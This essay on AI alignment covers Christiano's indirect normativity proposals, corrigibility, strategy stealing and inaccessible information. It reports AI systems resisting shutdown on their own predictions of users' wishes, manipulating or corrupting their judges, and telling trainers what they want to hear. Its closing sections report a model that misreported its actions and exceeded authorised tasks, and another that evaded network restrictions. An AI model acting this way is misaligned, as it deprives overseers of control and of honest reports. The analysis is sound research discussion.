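In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano tried to define mathematically a procedure for finding the right values. The definition has two parts, H and T. H is a mathematical description of one person's brain, which a computer could in principle find by searching for a model that fits detailed brain scans. T is a computer with unlimited speed and memory. In the definition, the person works with the computer for as long as they need, then outputs a number between 0 and 1. The AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

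The person has enough computing power to simulate the AI and see how it behaves, so the number can depend on what the AI does. In the comments on *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a post that brought the idea to the online forum LessWrong, Christiano expected that the person's first steps would include creating very pleasant surroundings and creating a community of colleagues by copying themselves or simulating worlds like Earth.

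The AI only has to reason about what number this process would produce, and nobody ever runs it. A blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2<sup>100</sup>", which is easy to define and very hard to compute. An AI might still be confident, for example, that torturing people would lower the number, because hardly anyone who thought about it for centuries would approve.

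Christiano asked for a single number rather than a list of values because a number gives the hypothetical person detailed control. That person could give the AI a high score for replacing itself with a completely different kind of agent if they decided its original design was a mistake. One commenter objected that the designers would still have to understand in advance how the AI uses the number, since they could not stop the AI later. This is partly a question of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano was not convinced that people must answer such questions themselves before building an AI.

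Christiano thought his 2012 proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. Its precision also made it easier for readers to identify exactly what was wrong with it, which they quickly did.

### Difficulties with the 2012 proposal

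The first difficulty is that an AI might not be able to learn anything useful about its own goal from the definition. A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* imagined replacing the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the scans, and adding an instruction to find them by trying every possibility. The definition would still pick out the same number. It would seem obvious to the designers, who know where the code came from, that torture would probably lower the number, but an AI that had only the definition couldn't tell.

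As a fallback, the proposal had the AI draw on people's understanding of one another, or ask them. The commenter doubted that this would work early on. The AI would need a usable model of a person before it could draw on that understanding, and people could not easily answer its questions because they do not know how to define "torture" formally either.

The AI would also have to act before it knew much about its goal. One commenter feared that it might consume the whole universe to compute the answer. Another replied that an AI clever enough to see that it should take over the world for the hypothetical person's sake could probably also see that it should not destroy the world in the process. The second commenter was more worried that an AI with realistic computing power would fail to do anything.

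Even if the AI predicted the hypothetical person perfectly, that person might reach a bad conclusion. Someone shut in a box for life with a moral question might give the wrong answer out of spite. Pleasant surroundings would make this less likely, but an unlimited computer also offers endless distractions. The person would have to keep their values steady for a very long time while organising an entire society of simulated colleagues. Christiano himself pointed out that anyone who found themselves with an infinitely powerful computer would soon realise that they were hypothetical, and he expected this to change his own views on how much hypothetical people matter. If people's real values are partly selfish, as another commenter suggested, the simulated people might direct the AI to benefit them instead of living people.

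People also disagree about how many moral questions the definition leaves open. In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a commenter liked Christiano's design because it takes fewer positions on what morality is than the proposal in the talk. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that the design just hides its moral assumptions in technical choices. Hunger, for example, makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, so a designer might leave it out of the brain model. But the ability to suffer from hunger may be part of what makes people care about others. Either choice could affect what the person concludes after hundreds of years. The two opinions are compatible, because a designer can avoid choosing a moral theory and still influence the result by choosing whose brain to model and how.

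In one of the more hostile comments from 2012, a reader compared the scheme to fixing global warming by first building a city on the moon devoted to the problem. The reader argued that people who had not been turned into simulations should work out what to do, with plenty of help from computers. Christiano later moved a long way toward this view, though for his own reasons.

### Keep people safe and let them think

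In the 2019 post on strategy stealing, Christiano described a policy with three parts:

1. Keep people safe and let them deliberate, or grow up, however they want.
2. Preserve as many of their options as possible while they work out what they want.
3. Once they have worked it out, listen to them and do it.

The strategy-stealing assumption matters most for the second part, because people need flexible influence to keep their options open.

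Christiano said that this was basically what he expected a corrigible AI to do. But he agreed with Yudkowsky that it would be a more realistic goal if someone could show how the behaviour follows from a reasonable utility function, a rule that scores each outcome, with higher scores preferred. In 2021 he sketched one in which the AI's utility is a rating of its behaviour by humans who have deliberated for a very long time, with access to everything the AI saw and did. The rating runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that nothing morally relevant happened.

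Suppose the AI has no idea whether people will eventually want to fill a distant galaxy with cities or leave it untouched. If it keeps them alive and in control of the galaxy, it can do well either way. Christiano hoped that even an AI that was very unsure about people's values could earn a high rating by keeping them safe and then listening to them. If so, a sufficiently competent AI would find that policy or a better one.

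So far this resembles the 2012 proposal, except that the people doing the rating are real. Christiano expected the change to make the design safer and easier to build. The AI would no longer have to reason about someone in circumstances that no human has experienced, and nobody would have to worry about what people do when they discover that they are hypothetical. Real people would still need something in place of the unlimited computer, so he expected the AI to provide what he called "amenities" for deliberation.

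But the people who will judge the AI now live in the same world as it. They depend on it for protection, because other people will have powerful AI too, and they have to trust it not to interfere with their thinking.

### Why the goal cannot simply be whatever people conclude

If the AI's goal is defined in the obvious way, as achieving whatever people eventually decide is good, the AI could succeed by changing what they decide. Building a flourishing civilisation across thousands of galaxies might be very hard, and persuading people that an empty universe is perfect might be much easier. If the AI's score depends only on people's final opinion, persuading them would be enough for a perfect score. The AI could also succeed by drugging the people who judge the outcome, or by replacing them.

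Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, described a related problem for an AI that learns its values while it works. Its current values strongly affect what it does, so it has many opportunities to influence what it learns next. Armstrong expected most value systems to resist further updates, since an AI usually achieves more of what it values now if its values stay the same. An AI that aims at people's eventual conclusions instead has a reason to steer people towards conclusions that are easy to satisfy, though it has no settled values to defend.

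One could instead tell the AI to aim at what people would have concluded if nobody had interfered with them. Christiano wanted to avoid this because it brings back an imaginary deliberation and many of the problems of the 2012 design. It is also unclear what the imaginary version should leave out. For example, people deliberating without an AI of their own might be attacked by someone else's AI and not survive long enough to finish.

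His solution was to keep the conclusion people actually reach as part of the goal and add a separate test of how they reached it. The test uses what he called narrow preferences, meaning what a person wants to happen to them over the next hour or so. These preferences are not especially wise, and include not tripping and breaking one's neck, or getting a hamburger after asking for one. Someone can have them without knowing whether they will be safe in five hours, or whether their AI-run company is earning money they can use later. Whether such preferences can guide an AI's larger plans is also disputed, but here they are used only to detect whether something has gone wrong with the person.

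### Multiplying the hours together

At the end of each short period, the person in effect estimates how much of their earlier self's value was lost as they changed. A loss of 0% means the change was ideal by the earlier self's standards, and a loss of 100% means nothing the earlier self valued about themselves is left. Almost all of the losses should be tiny, since people rarely change much in an hour.

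Eventually someone in this sequence becomes wise enough to understand everything the original AI understood, and more. That person gives the AI's achievements a final score, from 0% for a barren universe to 100% for one whose resources all go to the best possible use. Christiano also considered having them score the AI's conduct instead, with high marks for corrigible and efficient behaviour.

The AI's utility is the final score multiplied by the fraction of value that survived each period. If *F* is the final score and *L*<sub>1</sub>, *L*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the losses in each of *T* periods, then:

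*U* = *F* × (1 − *L*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *L*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *L*<sub>*T*</sub>)

People's hour-by-hour preferences don't cover preparing for the distant future, so the objective includes the final score. An AI that pursued only that score would have a reason to corrupt the judge, which is why the objective includes the other factors as well.

Christiano multiplied the factors because adding them would barely penalize murder. Suppose an AI kills someone and puts a robot accomplice in their place, all within an hour. By the standards of the person who died, that hour retains 0% of their value. But the robot reports that every later hour went perfectly and finally awards the universe 100%. A century has 876,000 hours, so if the AI averaged the hourly scores, the murder would lower its score by only about 0.0001% of the maximum. With multiplication, the single zero makes the whole product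 zero, however high the later scores are.

Small losses also matter if they keep happening, because they compound. A person who loses one millionth of their value every hour would not notice it on any given day, but after a century only about 42% would remain.

| Loss in each hour | Value left after a century | Value left after a thousand years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 42% | 0.02% |
| 1 in ten million | 92% | 42% |
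| 1 in a hundred million | 99% | 92% |

This is useful if the AI is slowly manipulating someone, because a plan that changes them for the worse by imperceptible steps should get a low score. But it requires whoever measures the losses to be extremely precise. Nobody can tell whether they lost a millionth of their value in an hour or a hundred-millionth, yet over a thousand years they would lose nearly everything at the first rate and 8% at the second.

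Some measurement errors would do no harm. If the measurement overstated every hour's loss by the same small amount, it would reduce the scores of all plans of the same length by the same proportion, and the AI would still rank those plans in the same order. Errors are dangerous when they depend on the plan, as when the measurement detects bereavement but not subtle persuasion. Errors could also distort the choice between plans of different lengths, because if each hour of thinking appears to cause some loss, the AI has a reason to hurry people towards a conclusion.

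The formula also has trouble with ordinary death. If a person dies in an accident and the AI treats this as a complete loss, the product is zero from then on, and the AI has no reason to prefer one later outcome to another. A workable version would need some way for other people to take over from the person who died. Christiano saw many problems with this way of combining the numbers, but he thought the direction was promising and expected something along these lines to work.

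People may also disagree about what counts as a loss. The commenter who liked the 2012 design worried that many people might want to freeze their moral views because of their social groups and how they gain status in them. By such a person's own standards, any good argument that changed their moral views would make them worse. Christiano's hourly score would then discourage the AI from helping them reflect, even though the scheme is meant to protect reflection.

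### Could the AI corrupt the hourly scores too?

The hourly scores protect the final judgement only if the AI cannot corrupt them. A reader of the 2021 proposal suggested that the AI might make small, hidden changes that added up until the people judging were no longer reliable.

Christiano hoped that any tampering serious enough to corrupt the final judgement would bring at least one of the hourly scores close to zero. He admitted that this works only if the people who check each hour, with whatever AI help they have, understand as much about what is happening as the AI does. If the AI knows that a particular conversation will leave someone unable to doubt it, the checkers must know that too. He called this the meat of the safety problem and said he spent almost all of his time on it.

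The proposal therefore changes what the overseers have to decide, without making oversight any easier. They only need to recognise when someone is interfering with the people who will later decide questions such as whether a civilisation of digital minds would be better than a biological one. Christiano thought tampering of this kind could be defined fairly simply. That seems right for murder and drugs, but much less clear for persuasion, because people may be just as pleased with how they have changed after hearing a skilled manipulator as after hearing a very good argument.

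### Is it safer to reflect in reality or in theory?

A second critic defended hypothetical reflection by arguing that an AI cannot damage it. The 2012 discussion had already raised the possibility that an AI might influence the hypothetical person to set a goal that was easy to satisfy. One answer was that the person's deliberation should take no input from the AI, at least until the people inside it were capable enough to deal with the AI safely. The deliberation is then a fixed piece of mathematics, so nothing the AI does in the real world changes the correct answer.

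The critic argued in 2021 that this lets an AI recover from early mistakes. The AI might begin with a very poor estimate of what the hypothetical person would conclude and do some foolish things as a result, but it would correct itself as it calculated more accurately. Relying on real people removes this protection, because if the AI acts on a poor estimate of their values and changes them in the process, it also changes the conclusion that was supposed to correct it.

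In the exchange, Christiano mostly discussed a different point, how accurately an AI has to imitate people to predict them. He thought an AI could make well-calibrated predictions about a person with far less computing power than a perfect imitation would need. But he had already conceded in the proposal that real people would not be isolated from the AI, and called this the proposal's most important complication. His answer to the critic has to come from the rest of the design. People need the AI near them for protection, and the hourly scores are there to detect the damage that isolation would have prevented.

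The critic is right that isolation protects the answer, but it leaves living people at risk. As some readers feared in 2012, an AI that pursued a hypothetical person's values might correct its estimate of them only after it had killed everyone. An AI that starts by keeping people safe has fewer opportunities for that mistake, if it does keep them safe and leaves their thinking alone. The choice therefore depends on whether an AI is more likely, early on, to misunderstand an abstract mathematical definition or to subtly corrupt the people around it. Christiano's answer is more convincing for the first few years of powerful AI, when the AI's ability to reason about such a definition would be weakest.

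The choice between the two methods need not be permanent. The critic suggested that once an AI was protecting the world without corrupting anyone, there would be time to learn how to simulate reflection properly. Simulation could let people explore dangerous ideas without anyone suffering the consequences in reality. Christiano also expected most people who reflected for long enough to move to emulations (digital versions of themselves) for the speed and other advantages. If living people keep control, they can set up something like the 2012 scheme later. They would then know far more about minds and computers than its designer did, and could stop if it went badly.

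### Deferring to future people, one step at a time

Christiano and his colleagues used a similar idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report on how to train an AI to reveal what it knows. Suppose an AI predicts what cameras will show after each possible action, and people choose the action with the best-looking prediction. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy humans regardless of what was really happening. The AI's predictions take the tampering into account, so in a sense the AI knows about it, but the people looking at the predicted images do not.

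Even a solution might not help people judge the distant future. The report concentrates on "narrow" questions, which are unambiguous and which people can already understand, such as "Did someone tamper with the camera?" The question "How good will the world be in a thousand years?" is not narrow, because people might need to know whether some alien form of life matters morally to answer it, and that may require concepts that nobody has yet.

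The report proposes to avoid this problem through a chain of delegation. A person uses the AI's honest answers to judge what might happen to them over the next 24 hours, and on that basis chooses who should make the next judgement. They will usually choose themselves a day later, because people tend to trust slightly older versions of themselves. They may choose someone else if they know of a wiser judge or are about to die, which helps the chain continue after an ordinary death. The next person does the same, and so on. If all goes well, the people in the chain gradually become wiser, until some of them understand the distant future well enough to have opinions about it.

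For example, someone in 2027 can judge whether their 2028 self would be doing well, then leave their 2028 self to judge 2029 and their 2029 self to judge 2030. They don't have to decide in 2027 whether the world of 2030 would be good. Guiding a civilisation this way is slightly frightening, but people already rely on their own judgement to plan from one year to the next.

The AI has to choose an action today, before any of these later people exist, so it must still predict what they would say. But it now predicts people living ordinary lives, under its protection, in futures it could bring about, rather than the lone brain with an infinite computer from the 2012 definition. Christiano gave this as an important reason for the new version. An AI capable of seeking power already has to predict the future fairly well, and it can learn a lot about ordinary people by observing them, but it might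 be unable to reason about the 2012 definition.

Christiano ideally wanted the people in the chain to be indistinguishable from the people who would really exist, so that none of them would conclude that they existed only to define an AI's goal. A reader objected that a long chain could lead into very unlikely futures, where people lived in circumstances the AI had never needed to understand. Christiano agreed that very alien people would be a problem, because they would be hard to predict and might behave strangely, so he wanted the chain to stay close to the people who would in fact exist. He added that the AI could reason about them in general terms, without predicting any particular thing they would say.

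The chain also gives the AI its reason to gather flexible influence. In one possible future, people are safe and content, but their AI has quietly let its rivals take almost all the resources. Nobody notices until the people finish deliberating and ask for something the AI cannot deliver. Since the AI can foresee their disappointment, it should choose a different path today. Christiano pictured this as the AI backing up from a bad future and exploring another. The people in the bad future only have to say what they want, and the AI registers that it cannot provide it. They don't have to compare their future with the alternatives.

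This works only if those people report their disappointment honestly, and they may have a strong reason not to. Suppose that after a century of reflection they realise that their AI made a terrible mistake in its first year. If they say so, the AI will avoid that mistake, and the world in which they and their children exist will never come about, so they might prefer to say they are satisfied. Christiano recognised that people might look for signs that a possible future was their own and favour it for that reason. The AI could then no longer learn from its predicted failures, and it would lose much of its incentive to acquire resources. He didn't think the strong form of the idea could work given this problem, and he had no clear remedy, though he believed that many other ways of defining an AI's values had a worse version of it.

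## Whether an AI under human direction can use plans people do not understand

An AI that gathers influence for people has to judge what is worth gathering. Wei Dai doubted that it could do this as well as an unaligned AI while people less capable than itself were directing it. In the comments on Christiano's 2019 post, he described a fundamental tension between corrigibility and long-term success, which he thought lay behind many of the eleven failures. His argument runs roughly as follows:

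1. People make mistakes about how to reach their own goals.
2. A corrigible AI respects people's present wishes, so it also respects the mistakes in them.
3. One such mistake is to pass over a subtle plan because it is hard to understand.
4. An unaligned AI doesn't have to satisfy anyone who makes this mistake, so it can use the plan.
5. A corrigible AI therefore can't match everything an unaligned AI can do.

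Dai compared the situation to playing chess against a superhuman AI. He might know that his opponent was getting into better positions, but that wouldn't help him find better moves. His only remedy would be to let his own AI choose every move, playing directly to win, whatever he thought of its choices.

Dai also doubted that an aligned AI could search for plans the way an unaligned AI does, because it would have no final goal to plan backwards from. Christiano answered that the aligned AI would look for a plan good for its user. He argued that even if it understood nothing about the user, it should do no worse than an AI looking for a plan useful for many different long-term goals.

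This answer puzzled Dai because Christiano had earlier warned against something similar. Christiano had written that a system could become incorrigible by accident if it worked out what its user values and then which behaviour is best according to those values. Christiano replied that optimising an estimate of someone's values is much worse than trying to do what they want. An AI that tries to do what someone wants can get into a good position to influence the world and ask the person later what they want, so its early guesses about their values matter less.

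### Which wishes the AI follows

Christiano's main reply was that Dai had the wrong kind of short-term preference in mind. Christiano meant something more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than "start a car company", which includes the user's own theory of how to make money. An AI that follows the broader instruction doesn't have to share the user's mistaken belief that a car company would make money.

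Dai objected that Christiano's earlier essays had described much narrower preferences. In one essay, the AI learns that its user wants to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and it doesn't pursue very different short-term goals for the sake of the user's long-term values. Such an AI seems fairly safe, but it would not outmanoeuvre a superhuman rival. Dai suspected that Christiano was, probably unintentionally, relying on narrow preferences to argue that the AI would be safe and on broad ones to argue that it would be competitive.

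Christiano explained that the narrow designs were components of a training method, iterated distillation and amplification. In each round, an overseer gets help from copies of the current AI, which makes the team more capable than any of its members. Researchers then train a new AI to imitate the team, learn its values or win its approval, and the new AI helps the overseer in the next round. The AI that people deploy has therefore learned from an overseer smarter than itself. Christiano expected this overseer's opinion of which resources matter to reflect everything unaligned AIs know about them.

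If the method works as Christiano hoped, it answers the second step of Dai's argument, because the AI is no longer limited by what the user doesn't know. But the amplified overseer would have to know everything a rival knows, and within a year Christiano came to doubt that it would.

### Six meanings of "short-term"

The two men also used the same words to mean different things. Issa Rice, another participant, listed six ways a preference could be short or long and asked Christiano which he meant.

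| What varies | "Short" | "Long" | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Concerns the near future | Concerns the distant future | Short |
| What the AI optimises | The value of its next action | A goal for the future as a whole | Short |
| Reflection | What the person wants now | What they would want after much more thought | Long |
| Search | Misses interesting consequences | Finds them | A separate matter, about how good the AI is at optimising |
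| Object of the AI's aim | Whatever the user wants, under that description | The particular things the user wants | A separate matter |
| Explanation | The person can understand the reasons unaided | The person can evaluate the reasons with AI help | Neither |

Dai's argument assumes that the AI follows the wishes a user has after little reflection, and so obeys the user as they are today, with all their misunderstandings. Christiano meant wishes about the near future that the user would hold after long reflection. Christiano was partly to blame for the confusion. He first denied using "narrow" and "short-term" interchangeably, then found that he had done so in an earlier essay and apologised.

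The row on time also drew an objection. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argued that if people ignored everything beyond the near future, they would want to eat sweets and junk food, so a corrigible AI would have to treat them as wanting that. Christiano replied that a preference about the near future can still depend on what happens later. People want to be well informed and in control next year largely because of what that would let them do in later years.

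He added that the distinction between short and long preferences-on-reflection matters mainly when the AI estimates them imperfectly. An AI with a poor idea of its user's values could still correctly judge that the user would rather keep control of a company than lose it.

Dai's complaint, restated in these terms, is that although the AI does not have to repeat its user's mistakes, it has to know what the user would think after correcting them, and someone has to be able to tell if the AI is wrong.

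### Understanding a plan and evaluating it

Christiano described the practical difficulty in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that people can't understand. They can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good. If they refuse because they don't understand it, they permanently give up a large range of things their AI could do.

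Dai suggested a middle way, in which people evaluate plans they cannot understand. By his definition, someone understands a plan when they grasp the reasons for it themselves, perhaps after an AI has answered their questions or given them video lectures. To evaluate a plan, they only need to take part in a procedure that scores how good it is. The procedure might use many AI assistants, and nobody involved has to understand the whole argument.

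Suppose Clara's AI advises her to buy a disused salt mine for $2 million, ten times what anyone else would pay, because it expects the mine to become extremely valuable in about ten years. An unaligned AI with the same information and money would buy it, but whether Clara can do the same depends on how her AI reached its conclusion.

- **Clara can understand the reasons.** The rock happens to suit a new way of storing energy. After a week of lectures she can explain this herself, and she buys the mine.
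- **Clara can only evaluate them.** The argument runs to thousands of pages of geology, engineering and forecasts of what other companies will build. She gives different parts to different assistants, asks another to look for errors, and buys if their combined score is high enough.
- **Clara can do neither.** The AI has learned from millions of examples which places tend to become important, and there is no chain of reasoning to divide up. Her assistants can confirm that the seller owns the mine, but not that it is worth $2 million.

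If Clara insists on understanding every plan, she loses the mine in all but the easiest case. Dai argued more generally that an AI that does only what a human can understand can't copy a superhuman strategy, so he guessed that Christiano must have evaluation in mind. Even if Clara only has to evaluate plans, she must still reject those that nobody can evaluate, so a rival that can use them will grow faster and her share of their combined wealth will shrink.

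She could test her AI's hunches by letting it make small purchases. This would work well for assets that pay off within months. It would help much less with a mine that takes ten years to pay off, because the best sites would be gone by the time the AI had a track record.

Christiano adopted neither of Dai's terms. He thought relying on people with AI help might be a reasonable way to find out what someone would prefer on reflection, but he didn't define the preference as the result of that procedure. On his view, Clara's AI should buy the mine if she would want it to after enough thought, even if she can't check the reasons today. That makes the AI more competitive, but she depends on its prediction of her future opinion.

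Dai asked what happens if a user fails to notice that some resource is valuable. Such resources include strategic locations, reputations and technologies with long lead times, as well as ordinary property. Christiano replied that a user who thinks other agents are gathering more useful resources would want their own AI to gather the same ones. This gives Clara a good reason to want the mine if she learns that sophisticated AIs are bidding for it, but it doesn't help her if they buy secretly or if she needs to bid before they do.

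### When the user reaches for the off-switch

An AI that acts on what people would want after reflection may disregard what they want now. Suppose the price of salt mines halves two years later, and Clara decides that her AI has made a terrible mistake and tries to turn it off. The AI predicts that if she studied the matter for a month, she would let it keep running.

MIRI's 2015 paper *Corrigibility* requires an AI to cooperate with "what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". If Clara is also the AI's creator, it has to let her turn it off, because she regards this as a correction. It must also tell her if the switch breaks, or repair it. Dai thought that an AI built to Christiano's version would resist being turned off if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that Clara would on reflection prefer it to keep running. He concluded that the two kinds of corrigibility were completely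 different, although Christiano had presented them as a broader and a narrower version of one idea.

Christiano answered that satisfying someone's preferences-on-reflection is not the same as being corrigible. People usually want their AI to be corrigible, so an AI that follows their preferences will usually be corrigible too. He accepted that people might on reflection prefer otherwise in some case, and suggested that it might be wise to enforce corrigibility even then, in case the AI was mistaken. Without special enforcement, he saw three possibilities:

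1. The AI behaves corrigibly.
2. It does something that people would, on reflection, like even better.
3. It makes a predictable mistake about their preferences, which an AI smart enough to follow this discussion might avoid.

Rice was not reassured, because people reflect to change their minds, so an AI that serves someone's reflective self will probably often displease their present self. Christiano's test was whether a person would rather have an AI that satisfied their actual preferences than any other kind. He regarded idealised reflection as the best available way to identify those preferences but admitted it could fail, for example if his reflective self turned out to be selfish and opposed to his current values.

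Dai also noticed that the argument now needed more than Christiano's claim that corrigibility is relatively easy to learn. An AI might learn that Clara wants it to be corrigible today, but learn the wrong way to extrapolate her views and conclude that she would want something else after reflection. It might also start from a mistaken model of her state of mind, or extrapolate the wrong person. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and said that not achieving this was the main way people were going to fail.

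The case for enforcing the off-switch seems strong. When an AI refuses to stop, Clara can't tell whether it has predicted her considered opinion correctly or has gone badly wrong, and an off-switch is meant for that situation. She also loses much less by having a switch that always works than by forbidding plans she does not understand. With the switch, she loses something only when she presses it by mistake, and the AI can still argue honestly that she shouldn't press it.

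Recent work on corrigibility has mostly kept the stricter requirement. For example, Nayebi (2026) restates the 2015 conditions, the first of which is that the AI shuts down when asked. That condition does not depend on what the person would conclude later.

A shutdown rule may not be enough to make an AI with other aims accept shutdown. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, the researcher Max Harms argued that earlier approaches treated corrigibility as a constraint on goals such as making the world good. Those goals give the AI reasons to resist shutdown, so he proposed making corrigibility its only goal. Harms agrees with most of Christiano's picture, but he thinks developers must train for corrigibility directly instead of expecting it to emerge. At the time of the interview, essentially no empirical work had followed from his proposal, and no benchmarks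 or training runs had tested whether it works.

### Knowledge that nobody can check or draw out

In the hardest version of Clara's purchase, her AI has information that she can neither check nor get it to explain. Christiano called such information inaccessible in 2020. He counts information as accessible if people can check it using other accessible information, or if the simplest model that gives the checkable answers also gives this one correctly, and as inaccessible otherwise. For example, what Alice will say tomorrow is accessible because people can wait and listen, but what she is thinking may be inaccessible, even if a model uses a detailed picture of her thoughts to predict her words.

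*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem by describing a world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there record the positions of the planets for a few hundred days and train a neural network that accurately predicts the planets' positions many days later. Anyone can check the predictions against the sky. Some part of the network presumably serves the same function as Newton's laws, but people cannot learn what it is just by seeing that the predictions are accurate.

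Whether people can understand a plan matters to strategy stealing because a good plan can exist without anyone being able to recognise it. Let A be a plan by which an unaligned AI makes paperclips, and let A* be a counterpart that would serve people as well as A serves the AI. An AI might be able to tell that A leads to paperclips, while nobody can get a trustworthy answer about whether A* leads to a future people would want. The strategy-stealing assumption would then be true in the sense that A* exists, but people would still lose because they couldn't identify it. The proof about Hex has a similar gap, since it shows that the first player has a winning strategy but not what that strategy is.

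Aiming for flexible influence makes the task easier, because people can ask which plan would put them in a good position next year instead of having to judge the distant future. But Christiano thought that even this information could be inaccessible, since it depends on which technologies will matter, what political alliances exist, and whether someone is manipulating the people who ask. For example, a bank statement shows a balance, but people need to know who controls the account and what would happen if they tried to spend the money.

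He compared people who rely only on checkable facts to a company that makes every decision by testing easily measured results. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure, such as customer goodwill, and its code would become impossible to maintain. He feared that people who ran superhuman businesses on checkable facts alone would fall behind just as quickly.

An unaligned AI could exploit inaccessible knowledge if any ambitious long-term goal happened to be accessible. For instance, a system that learned to predict its total reward over the next 50 minutes might generalise to the next 50 years and start planning to increase its reward over that period. A dangerous AI needs only some goal that benefits from gaining influence, whereas people specifically need access to how well their lives are really going.

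### Why training for honest answers might fail

The obvious remedy is to train the AI to report what it knows. When nobody can check its answers, the trainers would have to reward those that were plausible and consistent with one another. This would reward an honest AI, but also one that worked out which answer its trainers most wanted to hear. If Clara asks whether the mine is worth $2 million, the honest AI gives her its estimate, and the other gives her whichever figure she will find most convincing.

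Christiano worried that the second kind might be simpler. It already understands its trainers well enough to predict what they will reward, so it can answer every question with that prediction. The honest AI needs extra machinery to translate what it knows into words that people understand. Training that favours simple models might therefore produce the wrong one, and careful checking would at best give the two equal scores.

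He considered several ways to favour honesty. A trusted model could help check its slightly more capable successor, or researchers might learn enough about a model's internal workings to tell an honest model from one that says what people want to hear. Honesty might also take less computation, because the other kind of model has to work out the truth before deciding what to say. He saw no obvious solution but thought there were enough possibilities to make the problem exciting. He and his colleagues addressed the same problem in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge.

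One commenter proposed that Clara's AI estimate how well she could achieve a wide range of goals if she owned the mine, which would be simpler than asking whether the mine serves her values. This would come close to measuring flexible influence directly. The commenter conceded that this quantity is also inaccessible, because it depends on how Clara would do at goals she will never pursue. Christiano agreed that a way to measure it would be progress, though he thought it would leave out important things such as protecting people's deliberation.

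Dai asked whether the preferences-on-reflection in Christiano's 2019 reply might be inaccessible. Christiano said yes, because they depend on how good a situation really is, and people may have no way to get that judgement out of the AI. He also thought it not very plausible that amplification alone could solve alignment for ever more capable systems, because it would eventually encounter knowledge that the overseer's team never produces. This undercuts his earlier assurance that the overseer would know everything unaligned AIs know about resources. He said he had not become more pessimistic overall and was trying to identify the hard cases, which he expected other approaches to face too.

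Christiano counts this kind of failure as part of the alignment problem. In his view, if unaligned AIs realise that a resource is valuable and aligned AIs don't, or can't connect that fact with what their users want, then researchers have failed to build competitive aligned AI. Dai's objection would then be an example of the first failure on the 2019 list. This classification is fair, but it makes solving alignment a much larger task than building an AI that tries to help.

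A reviewer of Christiano's 2020 essay doubted that any method would unlock this knowledge without some loss of performance or safety. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips reasons directly about paperclips, whereas an AI that has learned by imitation has to reason about what a person would come up with. The reviewer expected this extra step to reduce performance, and thought any way of avoiding it would probably either reduce performance elsewhere or make the AI less safe. The reviewer therefore hoped for a period in which people had superhuman aligned AI and nobody had yet deployed an unaligned AI powerful enough to transform the world. People could use that time to build defences, and their AI would not have to match a rival's plans one by one.

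## AI and institutions that serve some aims better than others

Copying a rival's plan helps people little if the plan depends on a tool that works only for the rival's aims. Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. In the first, the tool is AI that nobody can align. In the third, it is an institution, such as a company or a government, that is easier to run well for some purposes than for others.

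### When alignment fails or costs something

In Christiano's example, every very capable AI ends up wanting paperclips. Someone who wanted a flourishing civilisation could build an AI with the same chips and engineers as someone who wanted paperclips, but would still get paperclips. Copying the other person's actions would not bring the same benefit, so the symmetry that Taylor's theorem needs would be missing.

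A milder version of the failure occurs if people can align AI but lose some performance by doing so. An aligned AI might act more cautiously than an unaligned one, or wait for a person to approve its plans. Researchers often call this loss the alignment tax. The harm depends on whether the loss happens once or every year. If people start with 99% of resources and lose a tenth of them once, they still have 98.9% of what remains. But a loss that slows their growth compounds, as it did for the slower of the two investment firms. In the table, the AI starts with 1% of resources and doubles them every year.

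| Yearly growth of people's resources | Time until the AI has as much as people do |
|---|---|
| 100% | Never |
| 99% | About 920 years |
| 90% | About 90 years |
| 50% | About 16 years |

Nothing can keep doubling for centuries, so the competition would probably end before the longer times had passed. A large majority can therefore tolerate a modest disadvantage. People who started with 99% and grew by 90% a year, while their competitors doubled, would still have 97% after twenty years. People who started with 60% would have only about 35%, so a small majority has much less room for error.

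OpenAI faced this trade-off in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

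Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to slacken when a task became difficult, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. An agent that keeps going without permission will sometimes achieve more than one that stops to ask, so a developer that insists on permission gives up some of what its agent could achieve.

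Safety problems also delayed OpenAI's work. Mint reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to train offline, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. A rival that didn't care about such incidents could have kept working.

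None of this shows that the models had long-term aims of their own, as the paperclip case requires. The tests also found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, which is some evidence that developers can detect poor alignment even where they can't yet prevent it. But models do not seem to become better behaved automatically as they become more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute found in simulations that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was more likely than two earlier models to attempt unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other systems depend on).

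### Hubinger's measure

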